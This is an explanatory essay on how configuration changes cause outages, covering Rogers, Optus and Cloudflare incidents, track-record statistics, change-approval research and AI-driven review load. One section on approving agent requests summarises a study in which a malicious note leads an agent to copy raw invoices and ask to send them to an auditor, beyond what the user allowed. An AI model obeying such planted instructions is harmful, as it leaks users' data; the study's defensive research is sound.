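The outage happened during the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to Rogers' core network. The core carries traffic between customers, Rogers' own services and the rest of the internet. Mobile phones, home internet and business lines all depended on the same core. Xona Partners considers this a common design choice rather than a flaw.

Routers use routing protocols to share information about where to send data. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) carries routes between different companies' networks, so it supplies routes to the whole internet. Open Shortest Path First (OSPF) carries routes between routers inside one network. Rogers' distribution routers, which sit between customers and the core, copied some BGP routes into OSPF, and a filter controlled which ones.

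The filter dealt with old addresses of Rogers' domain name servers, the machines that translate website names into numerical addresses. In phase six, Rogers deleted it to tidy up the configuration files. The failure then took 15 minutes:

1. At 4:43 in the morning, Rogers deleted the filter from the first distribution router.
2. The standard configuration of these routers allowed them to copy internet routes into OSPF, and only the filter had prevented it. They now passed on far too many routes.
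3. Within two minutes, the core routers began to fail as they ran out of memory and processing power.
4. By 4:58, the core could no longer carry traffic, and all services stopped across Canada.

The standard configuration was a latent misconfiguration, harmless until somebody removed the filter. The core routers had a second one, because nobody had limited how many routes they would accept. Such a limit could have kept the routers running through the flood of routes, according to Xona Partners.

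Engineers often leave old firewall rules alone because they can't tell what a deletion might break, and this filter shows that their caution can be justified. The filter probably looked like a leftover because it concerned old addresses, and a reviewer who read only the deleted lines would have had little reason to object. The danger came from the standard configuration and the missing limit, which the change didn't touch. To catch it, a whole-state check would have had to work out which routes OSPF would carry after the deletion and compare their number with what the core routers could handle.

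### From "High" to "Low"

Rogers had rated the first change in the series "High" risk and later ones "Medium". By the time the series reached the filter, the rating had dropped to "Low" because the earlier changes had succeeded. The public report doesn't give the scoring formula, so it isn't clear how much each success counted.

The low rating meant that staff didn't have to do three things:

- give the change additional scrutiny
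- get approval from higher levels of the company
- test the change in a laboratory before making it on the live network.

Rogers' normal process still included an audit of the new settings, but the audit missed the mistake. A more senior approver might have missed it too, unless they knew how the standard configuration treated internet routes.

The laboratory test looks more promising, but it would have caught the problem only if the lab had core routers with realistic limits and a realistic number of internet routes. In a small lab network, the deletion might have caused no trouble. Rogers had worked to make its lab match the live mobile network after the April 2021 outage, but Xona Partners found that its improvements since then didn't fully extend to the core. Restoring the three checks would therefore have made the 2022 outage less likely, but nobody can say by how much.

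Xona Partners' criticism of the rating doesn't depend on that. A change to how BGP routes enter OSPF in a core network should count as high risk whatever happened the week before, and industry practice is to test it in a lab first.

### What five successes can show

Suppose the first five phases were trials of exactly the same kind as the sixth, which is the best case for Rogers' algorithm. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of five successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵, which is 5% when *p* is about 45%. At the usual 95% confidence level, five successes therefore rule out only failure rates above about 45%.

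| Successes without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For long records, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of successes.

Five successes wouldn't justify a new rating even if the team expected far fewer than 45% of its changes to fail, as any competent team would. Suppose Rogers' engineers had previously made 20 comparable changes, one of which failed, and rated the work "High" because of that 5% failure rate. After five more successes, the record would be one failure in 25 changes, or 4%, and it would be odd to lower the rating from "High" to "Low" over a drop of one percentage point.

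The trials weren't of the same kind, either. The report describes the update before the filter deletion only as a different configuration update that finished without issues. The five successful phases gave some evidence that Rogers' staff could log in to the right routers and type commands correctly, but almost none about whether deleting this filter was safe. If we count only earlier deletions of similar filters, the record may have contained no successes, in which case we can't use it to rule out any level of risk.

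The early phases also seem to have had more protection. A "High" rating apparently required a lab test, which may have contributed to at least the first success. Suppose one phase in five contains a serious mistake, and testing catches 90% of these mistakes in time. With testing, 2% of phases fail, and the chance of five successes in a row is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Without testing, 20% fail. A company that stops testing after five tested phases succeed makes the next phase ten times as likely to fail, and it could not have predicted this increase from its record of successes.

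Finally, the harm from a failure doesn't shrink when earlier changes succeed. A disk replacement might have a 1 in 100 chance of cutting off 100 customers, and a routing change a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting off 12 million. The disk replacement is ten times as likely to fail, but the routing change cuts off an average of 12,000 customers, compared with one for the disk replacement.

### When a track record is good evidence

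Past success is evidence about risk. A company that ignored it would check its five-hundredth disk replacement as carefully as a new routing policy, leaving reviewers less time for the routing policy. The same reasoning is why standard changes don't need individual approval.

Lowering a risk score after each success is sound when people have done the same operation many times, on similar equipment and with the same checks that will apply next time. The record also has to be longer when a failure would do more harm. Three hundred clean disk replacements are plenty if a failure would inconvenience a hundred people. To show that a routing change has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping a national network, Rogers would need about 3,000 successes with that kind of change. No company makes the same core routing change that often, so the evidence has to come from testing the change itself.

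Failures also take time to appear. The filter deletion caused trouble in two minutes, so a clean result after a day would have been some evidence that the change was safe. At Knight Capital, moving the share counter looked like a success for seven years before the problem appeared.

A better scoring rule would count only successes with the same type of change, and no number of successes would lower the rating of a change that could take down the whole network. But somebody would have to decide which changes are of the same type, and a team in a hurry would be tempted to define the types broadly.

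A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of a system first and widens it only while health measures stay good. This deliberately produces relevant successes, because a change that works on one machine is direct evidence about the next. But the first part has to be isolated from the rest. Starting with a single router would probably not have helped Rogers much, because routers using OSPF pass routes on to each other, and its core began failing within two minutes of the first deletion.

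### Fourteen hours to find the cause

Rogers made several configuration changes in the same maintenance window, the overnight period it set aside for such work, but never confirmed to Xona Partners exactly how many. When the core failed, the response team suspected two change tickets and at first concentrated on rolling back one. Technicians also looked mainly at the core routers, which had crashed, although the fault was in the distribution routers. Xona Partners thinks the number of changes contributed to this wrong diagnosis.

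The window contained four changes, so the engineers had to consider each one as a possible cause, along with six pairs that might be harmful only together. A single change would have been an obvious suspect. Undoing all four would have avoided the guessing, but that required access to every router involved, which Rogers had lost.

Engineers normally reached the routers through a management network that ran over the same core, so when the core crashed, remote staff couldn't log in or read the error logs. Rogers' operations centre had no backup connection from another provider, and it took staff just over two hours to get there. Many employees couldn't call each other because they used Rogers phones. Close to five hours into the outage, the company was sending SIM cards from rival operators to its sites. The routers' manufacturers, who might have recognised the problem, weren't actively involved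 in the early stages.

At 6:00, Rogers' chief technology officer told his counterparts at two competitors about the outage and warned them of possible cyberattacks. The warning was a reasonable precaution, but it suggests that senior staff still didn't know, more than an hour after the deletion, that the company had caused the outage itself.

The engineers took about 14 hours to identify the distribution routers as the source. Restoring service took much of another day, partly because Rogers let mobile phones reconnect gradually so that millions of them wouldn't overload the network at once. Rogers had learned to do this from the 2021 outage.

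During the outage, many customers couldn't call 911. Phones can use another company's network for emergency calls, but Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting, so many phones didn't switch.

### What Rogers changed

| Problem in July 2022 | Rogers' response |
|---|---|
| The core routers had no limit on incoming routes | Overload protection on core and distribution routers |
| The risk rating fell after earlier successes | A new algorithm, with a "restricted" type of change that needs stricter review |
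| Lab testing was limited | Lab tests that count towards the risk rating |
| Engineers lost access when the core failed | A separate management network and connections from other providers |
| Staff couldn't reach each other | SIM cards from other operators for everyone on the response teams |
| Routers didn't restore their old settings automatically | Automatic rollback on some routers |
| Mobile and fixed-line services shared one core | Two separate cores, still unfinished when Xona Partners reported |

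The overload protection matters most for preventing a repeat. Like a limit on Knight's outgoing orders, it works whatever causes the flood, including mistakes no reviewer has thought of.

The new algorithm would have rated the filter deletion "High". This is weak evidence that the algorithm works, because Rogers designed it after the outage, and Xona Partners says its value will be clear only in use. One clear advantage is that a lab test can lower the rating. A lab test is better evidence than an earlier success because it concerns the change someone is about to make.

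Rogers planned to spend $261 million separating the two cores, which limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't prevent one. Xona Partners notes that this protection also depends on Rogers not making the same faulty upgrade to both cores at once. Rogers also announced more than $11 billion of network investment over three years, but most of that had little to do with the outage.

The CRTC accepted that the measures had addressed the cause. In *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball*, Morin (2024) told Rogers to report by July 2025 on whether the measures were still working and how far the separation had progressed.

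### Fifteen successful firewall upgrades at Optus

A failure at Optus, an Australian telephone company, followed a longer run of successes. On 18 September 2025, most emergency calls failed for almost 14 hours in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association, reproduces a detailed summary of Kerry Schott's independent review. Of 605 attempted calls, 150 connected. Newell reports in *Optus triple-0 failure* that the outage was linked to two deaths.

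Nokia, a contractor, was upgrading 18 firewalls for Optus. According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), the first 15 upgrades succeeded and the sixteenth caused the outage. Before that upgrade, engineers locked a call gateway without first redirecting its traffic. Ordinary calls soon took another route, but most emergency calls didn't.

Fifteen successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% if all the firewalls are treated as alike. Only six of the earlier upgrades involved the same type of firewall, and six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. An Optus engineer added the step of locking the gateway "to err on the side of caution". Nobody had locked a gateway in any of those six upgrades, so they provided no evidence about the risk of locking this one without redirecting its traffic.

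The chief executive nevertheless said afterwards that Optus had completed similar upgrades successfully and that this one deviated from established processes, according to Information Age's *Human error caused deadly outage*. But Optus' own submission, as described in iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*, says that Nokia had chosen an outdated written procedure that left out the redirection, and that three Nokia staff had reviewed the choice. Surfing Complexity points out that the engineer who did the work then followed that procedure correctly.

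As at Rogers, a low rating removed scrutiny. The work skipped a deeper engineering review because Nokia classed it as having "no impact", and the firewall's low-risk label kept it from Optus' senior change board. But neither account of the review connects these ratings to the earlier successes. The case therefore supports the point about counting unlike changes, but does not show that a second company had a scoring rule like Rogers'. The Australian regulator took Optus' mobile business to court in July 2026, alleging that it breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026).

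Optus also had a latent misconfiguration. It had earlier cut a timer for emergency calls from 600 seconds to 10 so that some Google phones, which couldn't reach the emergency number again after a failed call, could retry sooner. In September, according to TelSoc, the short timer seems to have made blocked calls less likely to move to another company's network. Optus has since set it back to 600 seconds.

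## What surveys and field data say about change size, speed and approval

Many software companies have started releasing more often with less formal approval, and they think this has made their systems safer. The Rogers and Optus cases seem to call for the opposite, sending more changes to senior reviewers, because at both companies a low risk rating excused a change from stricter review.

### Approval boards and small releases

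Formal change management, as ITIL describes it, assumes that reviewers have limited time. Standard changes skip individual approval so that reviewers can concentrate on serious changes, which often go to a change advisory board. The board assesses and ranks changes and decides when they should happen. For example, a board member might warn an engineer who wants to upgrade a payment system on Friday that the accounts department closes its books that night.

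Continuous delivery is the practice of making small changes, testing each one automatically and releasing it soon after it passes. Its supporters think approval boards cause harm by delaying changes, which then pile up and go out together. Suppose a team makes 50 changes a quarter, each with a 1% chance of a fault. If the team releases them all together, the chance of at least one fault is about 39%, and engineers have to look for the cause among 50 changes. If it releases them one at a time, each release has a 1% chance of a fault, and the latest change is the most likely cause. That change is also easy to undo, since nobody has built anything on it yet.

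Either way, the expected number of faults is 0.5 per quarter. Small releases may reduce that number because a short change is easier to review and test, but the stronger argument for them is that engineers can find and repair faults sooner.

### DORA's surveys

The best-known evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google that surveys people who work in software. *State of DevOps 2019* used about 1,000 responses from that year and drew on more than 31,000 collected over six years. DORA measures how often a team releases, how long a finished change takes to reach users, what share of changes cause a failure, and how long recovery takes. The first two measures describe throughput, and the last two roughly describe stability.

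Teams that release faster also tend to have lower failure rates. According to *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a short guide to the research, "elite" teams release many times a day and fewer than 15% of their changes fail. Low performers take months to release a change, and 46% to 60% of their changes fail.

Part of this gap may come from spreading the same faults over more releases, so a lower failure rate doesn't show that a team's work contains fewer faults. In the example above, splitting the quarterly release cuts the failure rate from 39% to 1% without removing any faults. A team that releases 20 times a week with a 10% failure rate has two failures a week, whereas a team that releases twice a year with a 50% failure rate has one a year. The fast team may still have less downtime, because elite teams recover in minutes instead of weeks.

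In 2019, DORA also tested whether more formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. It "found no evidence to support this hypothesis", in a passage quoted by Redgate, a database software company. The data did support DORA's other hypothesis, that extra approvals lead to slower, larger and less frequent releases. DORA therefore recommends peer review during development, backed by automated checks. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* explains that this can also satisfy regulators, who often require someone other than the author to approve a change.

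Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* cites a more dramatic figure, that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. But an approval board that meets every two weeks makes daily releases impossible, so its company will score badly on speed even if the board prevents some failures. The lack of a measured effect on failure rates is stronger evidence against boards, although a survey can easily miss a modest benefit.

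Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending all changes to a board didn't correlate with better availability or fewer failures. Under ITIL, standard changes aren't supposed to go to a board, so the finding is mainly evidence against misusing ITIL. Forrester wants to reform change management, not abandon it. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* associates effective change management with automated testing and less manual approval, but both companies sell automation.

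All of these are correlations, and in DORA's surveys they rest on what respondents report about their own teams. Someone frustrated with their employer may describe both the approval process and the results as worse than they are. A company may also have set up a board because it kept having outages, so boards and outages would be correlated even if boards helped. DORA gives a margin of error of 3% for 1,000 respondents, but that assumes a random sample, and people who choose to answer a survey about software delivery are probably not typical. The surveys are decent evidence that many organisations release quickly without becoming unstable, but they don't show what would happen if a particular company abolished its board.

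The same caution applies to DORA's findings on AI. DXCoach's *AI Impact Brief*, a marketing document, reports that in the 2024 data a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% drop in throughput and a 7.2% drop in stability. The brief attributes this to larger batches of code, as a supporter of continuous delivery would expect. Respondents also reported better code quality, so the code may have seemed better to the people who wrote it while releases became less stable.

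A year later, the result for throughput had reversed. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. According to Harvey's (2025) summary in *DORA 2025*, AI now improved throughput but often reduced stability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see speed improve first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. He seems to expect stability to follow, but the 2025 survey didn't show that. The report also describes AI adoption as nearly universal, which leaves few non-users for comparison.

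### How often changes cause failures

Company records avoid some of these problems because they count actual failures. The older studies come from Google and Facebook. In *Evolve or Die* (2016), Govindan, Minei and colleagues analysed more than 100 serious failures in Google's network and found them evenly spread across different types of network. *The Zero Touch Network* (2016), another Google paper, reports that many past failures happened during a network management operation.

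That timing suggests that the work caused failures, but to judge this we need to know how often Google was working on some part of the network. If it was half the time, we would expect half of the failures to coincide with the work by chance. Google evidently considers the link causal, since a later paper, *CAPA*, calls management operations a major source of outages. *CAPA* says that the precautions are well known but hard to enforce, and describes a system meant to keep the network running without relying on "the good intentions of every engineer and operator".

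At Facebook, thousands of engineers updated the site's configuration thousands of times a day, and *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) treats the resulting errors as a major source of outages. The typical change may still have been safe, because at 3,000 changes a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would cause about one outage a month. In a podcast from Meta (2026), Facebook's parent company, the host says there is a good chance of finding a configuration change behind any major site's outage. This is his impression rather than a count, and he adds that Meta hadn't had a major sitewide outage for a while.

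The most useful figures on approval come from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* covers more than a million changes that a sample of firms made in 2019:

| Type of change | Number | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

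Changes accounted for 7.4% of all incidents that customers noticed, but 24% of those that firms rated high severity. So a failed change tends to do more harm than other kinds of failure.

Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards didn't reject a single one all year. The FCA therefore doubts that they provide much assurance. That may be too harsh on the boards that did reject some changes, because engineers who expect questions may prepare better or drop a weak proposal, but this defence is less convincing for boards that rejected nothing. The higher failure rate of major changes doesn't show whether boards prevent failures, since firms send changes to a board because they are risky. Emergency changes had a faster approval process and failed no more often than the rest, but the FCA points out that an incident was often already open, so a new problem might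 not have been counted separately.

The FCA's evidence on speed is mixed. Firms with smaller and more frequent releases had fewer failures, but so did firms with less old technology, and these were often the same firms. Firms that described more of their work as "DevOps", which combines development and operations and usually involves frequent releases, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA draws no definite conclusion from this because its main sample had only 23 firms. Firms also said some large changes, especially those required by new regulations, are hard to divide into small ones.

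### When output doubles and reviewers don't

AI coding tools are a new test of continuous delivery because they make changes easier to produce without making them easier for people to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured as merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of edits that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

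The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

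These percentages understate the change, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group therefore commented on more pull requests than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

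The available measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as a slight drift. The share that reversed earlier work declined slightly. Bug fixes grew faster than new features, but the data don't show whether they repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely than usual to open a bug fix, once the comparison accounted for how busy they were.

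This is fairly good evidence that quality didn't collapse, but it provides little evidence about slower harm. People can reverse a fault only after they notice it, and Knight's broken counter went unnoticed for seven years. The study had no outage records, so its result doesn't contradict DORA's finding on stability. It also covers mostly application code at one company that was unusually keen on AI.

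The median pull request at this company grew from 35 lines to 61, and lines changed per developer more than doubled. Continuous delivery relies on frequent, small changes, but AI made the company's changes larger as well as more frequent.

The main problem at He and colleagues' company seems to have been volume, rather than reviewers being careless with AI-written code in particular. Compared with the same author's other pull requests that month, and allowing for size, AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues, studying 278,790 review conversations elsewhere, found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written changes less, but they reported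 checking them in much the same way.

Data from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub are similarly mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents received no review. But in projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the people's. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's. The comments people wrote differed more. About a quarter of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human work.

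### Approving an agent's requests one at a time

Reviewers of pull requests can wait until they have time, but many agents stop in the middle of a task to ask permission for the next step. A user may face hundreds of these requests in one session, and the tendency to stop reading them is called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, which sell such agents, call it a core vulnerability. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit or a need to keep moving, so a company shouldn't take this as a sign of growing trust.

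Some users turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything automatically. In 31, the request was uninformative, such as a request to run a setup script that didn't show what the script would do. These counts don't show how much riskier automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions with it went well. Anthropic's data, as the Singapore document describes them, suggest that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, which may be another way of supervising it.

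Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how well people judge such requests. In one of their examples, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the user remembers what went into the file.

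In the experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

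Fatigue can't explain much of the 55%, since each person judged at most 12 requests after two practice ones. People mostly lacked the information they needed. The summary's advantage over the full log is uncertain, as the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The summary also didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display.

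Supervision is probably harder in practice than in the experiment, where half of the requests were unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand is likely to pay less attention. Better information also takes longer to read. At the speeds in the table, reviewing 200 requests would take about 54 minutes with the short description and over two hours with the full log.

ITIL's standard change is a sensible answer to this kind of overload, and better than approving everything. But it has the same weakness here as it did at Rogers, where a good record lowered the risk rating of a different change. "Send a file to an approved recipient" is the kind of action a company would approve in advance.

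### How far the two positions conflict

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A small, tested release that a team can easily undo is a good candidate for a standard change, and ITIL now allows peer or automated approval. The evidence against sending every change to a board is fairly consistent, though mostly correlational. The two sides mainly disagree about serious changes that can't be divided, such as replacing a payment system. The surveys give little reason to expect a board to prevent many faults in these changes, but they don't justify skipping expert review or a realistic test.

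Neither approval nor small releases reliably prevent harmful combinations of changes. Reviewers who approve changes one at a time can miss them, and fifty changes form the same number of pairs whether a team releases them together or separately. Small releases help if the harm appears immediately, because the latest change must then be part of the cause. Undoing it will usually stop the damage, though at Knight the rollback made things worse. Small releases help much less if the combination stays harmless until some later event. Splitting a change can also hide a problem from reviewers. For example, giving a supplier access to a test server and giving that server access to customer data look safer as two requests than as one.

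A board could be useful here because many boards act more like "flight control" than like an inspector, though the FCA treats this as a criticism. Just as flight control keeps planes apart, a board that sees the whole week's schedule might notice two changes that shouldn't happen on the same night. But it is unlikely to remember a setting from seven years ago, and it can't meet often enough for a company that makes thousands of changes a day.

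Faster output makes the problem worse. At the company in He and colleagues' study, 3.1 times as many changes in a month made almost ten times as many pairs of changes. Most of those pairs are harmless, since the company keeps its code in more than a thousand separate repositories. But a reviewer with twice as many changes to approve has less time to check which ones affect each other.

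## Cloudflare, 2025: two reviewed changes that were harmful only together

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, also runs 1.1.1.1, a popular free DNS resolver that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. On 14 July 2025, Cloudflare added a switched-off test location to a service that nobody used yet. Within minutes the resolver stopped working worldwide, and for 62 minutes many of its users could open hardly any websites. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to that change and to a mistake made 38 days earlier, which had had no effect until then.

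### How Cloudflare ties addresses to locations

Suppose a company's branches all share one phone number, and each call goes to the nearest branch. If one branch closes, its callers reach another. But if every branch cancels its line on the same day, nobody gets through, even though the staff are still at their desks.

The resolver works in much the same way. Cloudflare's data centres in hundreds of cities share the resolver's addresses, a method called anycast. Each data centre uses BGP to announce that it accepts traffic for those addresses, and other networks route traffic to one of them, usually one nearby. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), an outside account from a firm that monitors internet connections, explains that this protects users when one location fails. It doesn't help when every location withdraws its announcement.

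Some of Cloudflare's customers have to keep their data in a particular region, so not every service should be available everywhere. Cloudflare gives each service a "service topology", which specifies the locations that should receive its traffic. The resolver's topology included every location. Assigning an address to the wrong service can change where the internet can reach that address.

### From 6 June to 14 July

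| Date | Change | State of the new service | Locations announcing the resolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | Cloudflare prepares a regional service and includes the resolver's addresses by mistake | Not in use | All |
| 14 July | Cloudflare adds an offline test location to that service | Still not in use | None |

The June change had no effect on the network because the new regional service hadn't started. The July change made Cloudflare's systems refresh their routes worldwide. The systems now treated the resolver's addresses as part of the regional service, whose only location was offline, so every data centre stopped announcing those addresses. Cloudflare doesn't explain why the regional service's location replaced the resolver's own list of locations instead of being added to it.

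Only the June change was wrong. The July change was correct and would have done nothing without the June mistake. The July test may have affected only when the outage happened, because the June mistake would probably have caused trouble anyway at the next refresh or when the new service started. The resolver might then have disappeared from everywhere outside the new service's region.

Latent misconfigurations like this one tend to accumulate because people quickly fix settings that break something and leave the rest. Suppose a company introduces one latent fault a month. If each stays hidden for 38 days, the company has one or two at any time. If each stays hidden for seven years, as Knight's broken counter did, it has about 84, and any new change could activate one.

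### What each check could have found

Cloudflare's alerts monitored the health of its services. The resolver stayed healthy for 38 days, so no alerts fired. On 14 July, the alerts fired at 22:01 UTC, 13 minutes after that day's change and nine minutes after traffic began to drop.

Several engineers had reviewed the release, although Cloudflare doesn't make clear whether this means the June change, the July change or both. A reviewer in June had a fair chance of noticing that the resolver didn't belong there, although the edit brought in its familiar addresses through a reference to the resolver service, so they may not have been visible. A reviewer in July would have seen an offline location and an unused service, and would have had to look up which addresses that service included.

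| Check | 6 June | 14 July |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the change alone | Could find the resolver in the wrong service | Finds nothing wrong |
| Monitoring traffic | Finds nothing wrong | Finds the outage after nine minutes |
| Testing "no address belongs to two services" | Finds the mistake | Finds the mistake |
| Testing "every working location announces the resolver" | May find nothing wrong | Finds that no location would announce it |
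| Staged rollout | Finds nothing wrong | Could find the resolver missing from the first location |

Both tests in the middle of the table are whole-state checks. The first would have been more useful because it could have found the mistake before it had any effect, and it doesn't require anyone to predict this particular accident. The second depends on what the software computes for a service with no active location, and Cloudflare doesn't say whether a refresh in June would already have removed the resolver.

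A staged rollout would not have helped in June, because the change would have looked fine at every stage. In July it would have kept the harm small. After the first data centre stopped announcing the resolver, anycast would have sent its users to another one, and most of them would have noticed little. But a team that watched only for failed requests could then have missed the fault. To notice it, they would have had to see the resolver's traffic at that data centre drop to zero, and that traffic isn't an obvious thing to watch during a change to a different service.

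### Two address systems and a slow repair

The July change skipped a staged rollout because Cloudflare was partway through replacing the system that manages its addresses. The old system attached lists of data centres to blocks of addresses. Opening a data centre meant updating many lists consistently, and each update went to the whole network at once. The new system doesn't need hard-coded addresses to describe where a service should run, and it can release changes gradually. During the move, Cloudflare had to keep both systems running and copy data between them.

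A company in this position must maintain two versions of the same information while still facing the old system's risks. Cloudflare promised to retire the old system sooner, which makes sense, though the migration requires more changes.

Engineers reverted the configuration at 22:20. The data centres began announcing the addresses again almost at once, which brought traffic back to Cloudflare, but only to about 77% of its earlier level. By then, about 23% of the servers at the edge of the network had automatically removed the settings they needed to accept traffic for those addresses.

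To restore the missing settings, the engineers had to use Cloudflare's change management system, which normally rolls out an update at each location over several hours for safety. They tested the repair in a few locations and then sped up the rollout, and the resolver was back to normal at 22:54. The revert had restored the desired state but had not undone everything that automated programs did while that state was wrong. Safely repairing a quarter of the servers also took longer than withdrawing the addresses everywhere.

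### Latent faults in other networks

The outage also exposed a route in another company's network. At 21:54, an Indian network belonging to Tata Communications appeared to take over the addresses from 1.1.1.0 to 1.1.1.255. ThousandEyes at first reported that a hijack had disrupted access to websites, and corrected the report four hours later. Tata's route had probably existed for some time, but other networks had preferred Cloudflare's. Before Cloudflare took over these addresses in 2018, people often used them for tests and internal networks, so unused routes of this kind could still exist. Cloudflare had registered cryptographic proof that Tata's route was invalid, but some networks passed it on anyway.

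A more complicated combination caused a Google outage on 2 June 2019, with heavy packet loss in several regions for between 3 hours 19 minutes and 4 hours 25 minutes. Google Cloud (2019) blamed "two normally-benign misconfigurations" and a software bug. Google had set the programs that control its network to stop during maintenance, and had made the software that runs them eligible for a rare type of maintenance. The bug then allowed maintenance at one location to stop these programs at several others. The network ran without them for a few minutes before it withdrew routes between some locations, and recovery was slow because Google had to rebuild lost configuration data. Removing one wrong reference would have prevented the Cloudflare outage, and a reviewer could have recognised it as wrong. The Google outage required three faults, and someone who examined either setting alone might reasonably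 have accepted it. Google decided to make its software refuse any request to stop several locations at once, which also protects against combinations that nobody has found yet.

### The outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare had two larger outages before the end of the year. Each started with configuration that reached the whole network within seconds or minutes, while a gradual rollout was already under way.

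On 18 November, most of the traffic through Cloudflare's network failed for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were gradually changing permissions on a database. Every five minutes, a query on this database produced a file used to detect bots. The query was written for access to only one set of tables, and the new permissions gave it access to a second, so it filled the file with duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 traits of web traffic. The duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200 in the software that read it, and the software crashed.

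The gradual rollout made this harder to diagnose. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. The engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare had staged the database change but not the distribution of the file that depended on it.

On 5 December, an outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). The company was raising a memory limit to protect customers from a newly discovered security hole, and it released this change gradually. An internal test tool didn't support the new limit, so engineers turned the tool off, which seemed harmless because it had no effect on customers. But they used a system that updates every server within seconds, and turning the tool off triggered a bug that had existed for many years.

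The engineers followed a standard procedure that had worked several times before, but they had never used it on this type of rule. As with Rogers' earlier network changes, the past successes involved a different operation, so they didn't show that this one was safe.

### Code Orange

After the December outage, Cloudflare froze changes to its network. On 19 December it announced a programme, described in *Code Orange* (2025), that took priority over all other work. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to employees, then to free customers and then to larger groups, and its system automatically reversed a release if it detected a problem. But a configuration change reached 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare wanted to release configuration changes the same way as software by the end of March 2026. Each team would define how to measure success, how fast to proceed and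 what to do if a stage failed.

The programme itself caused an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new task meant to replace risky manual work by removing addresses that customers no longer needed. The task was supposed to fetch only the addresses awaiting deletion, but its request left a value blank, so it received all the address blocks that customers had brought to Cloudflare and began deleting them. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would take, but not the task running on its own.

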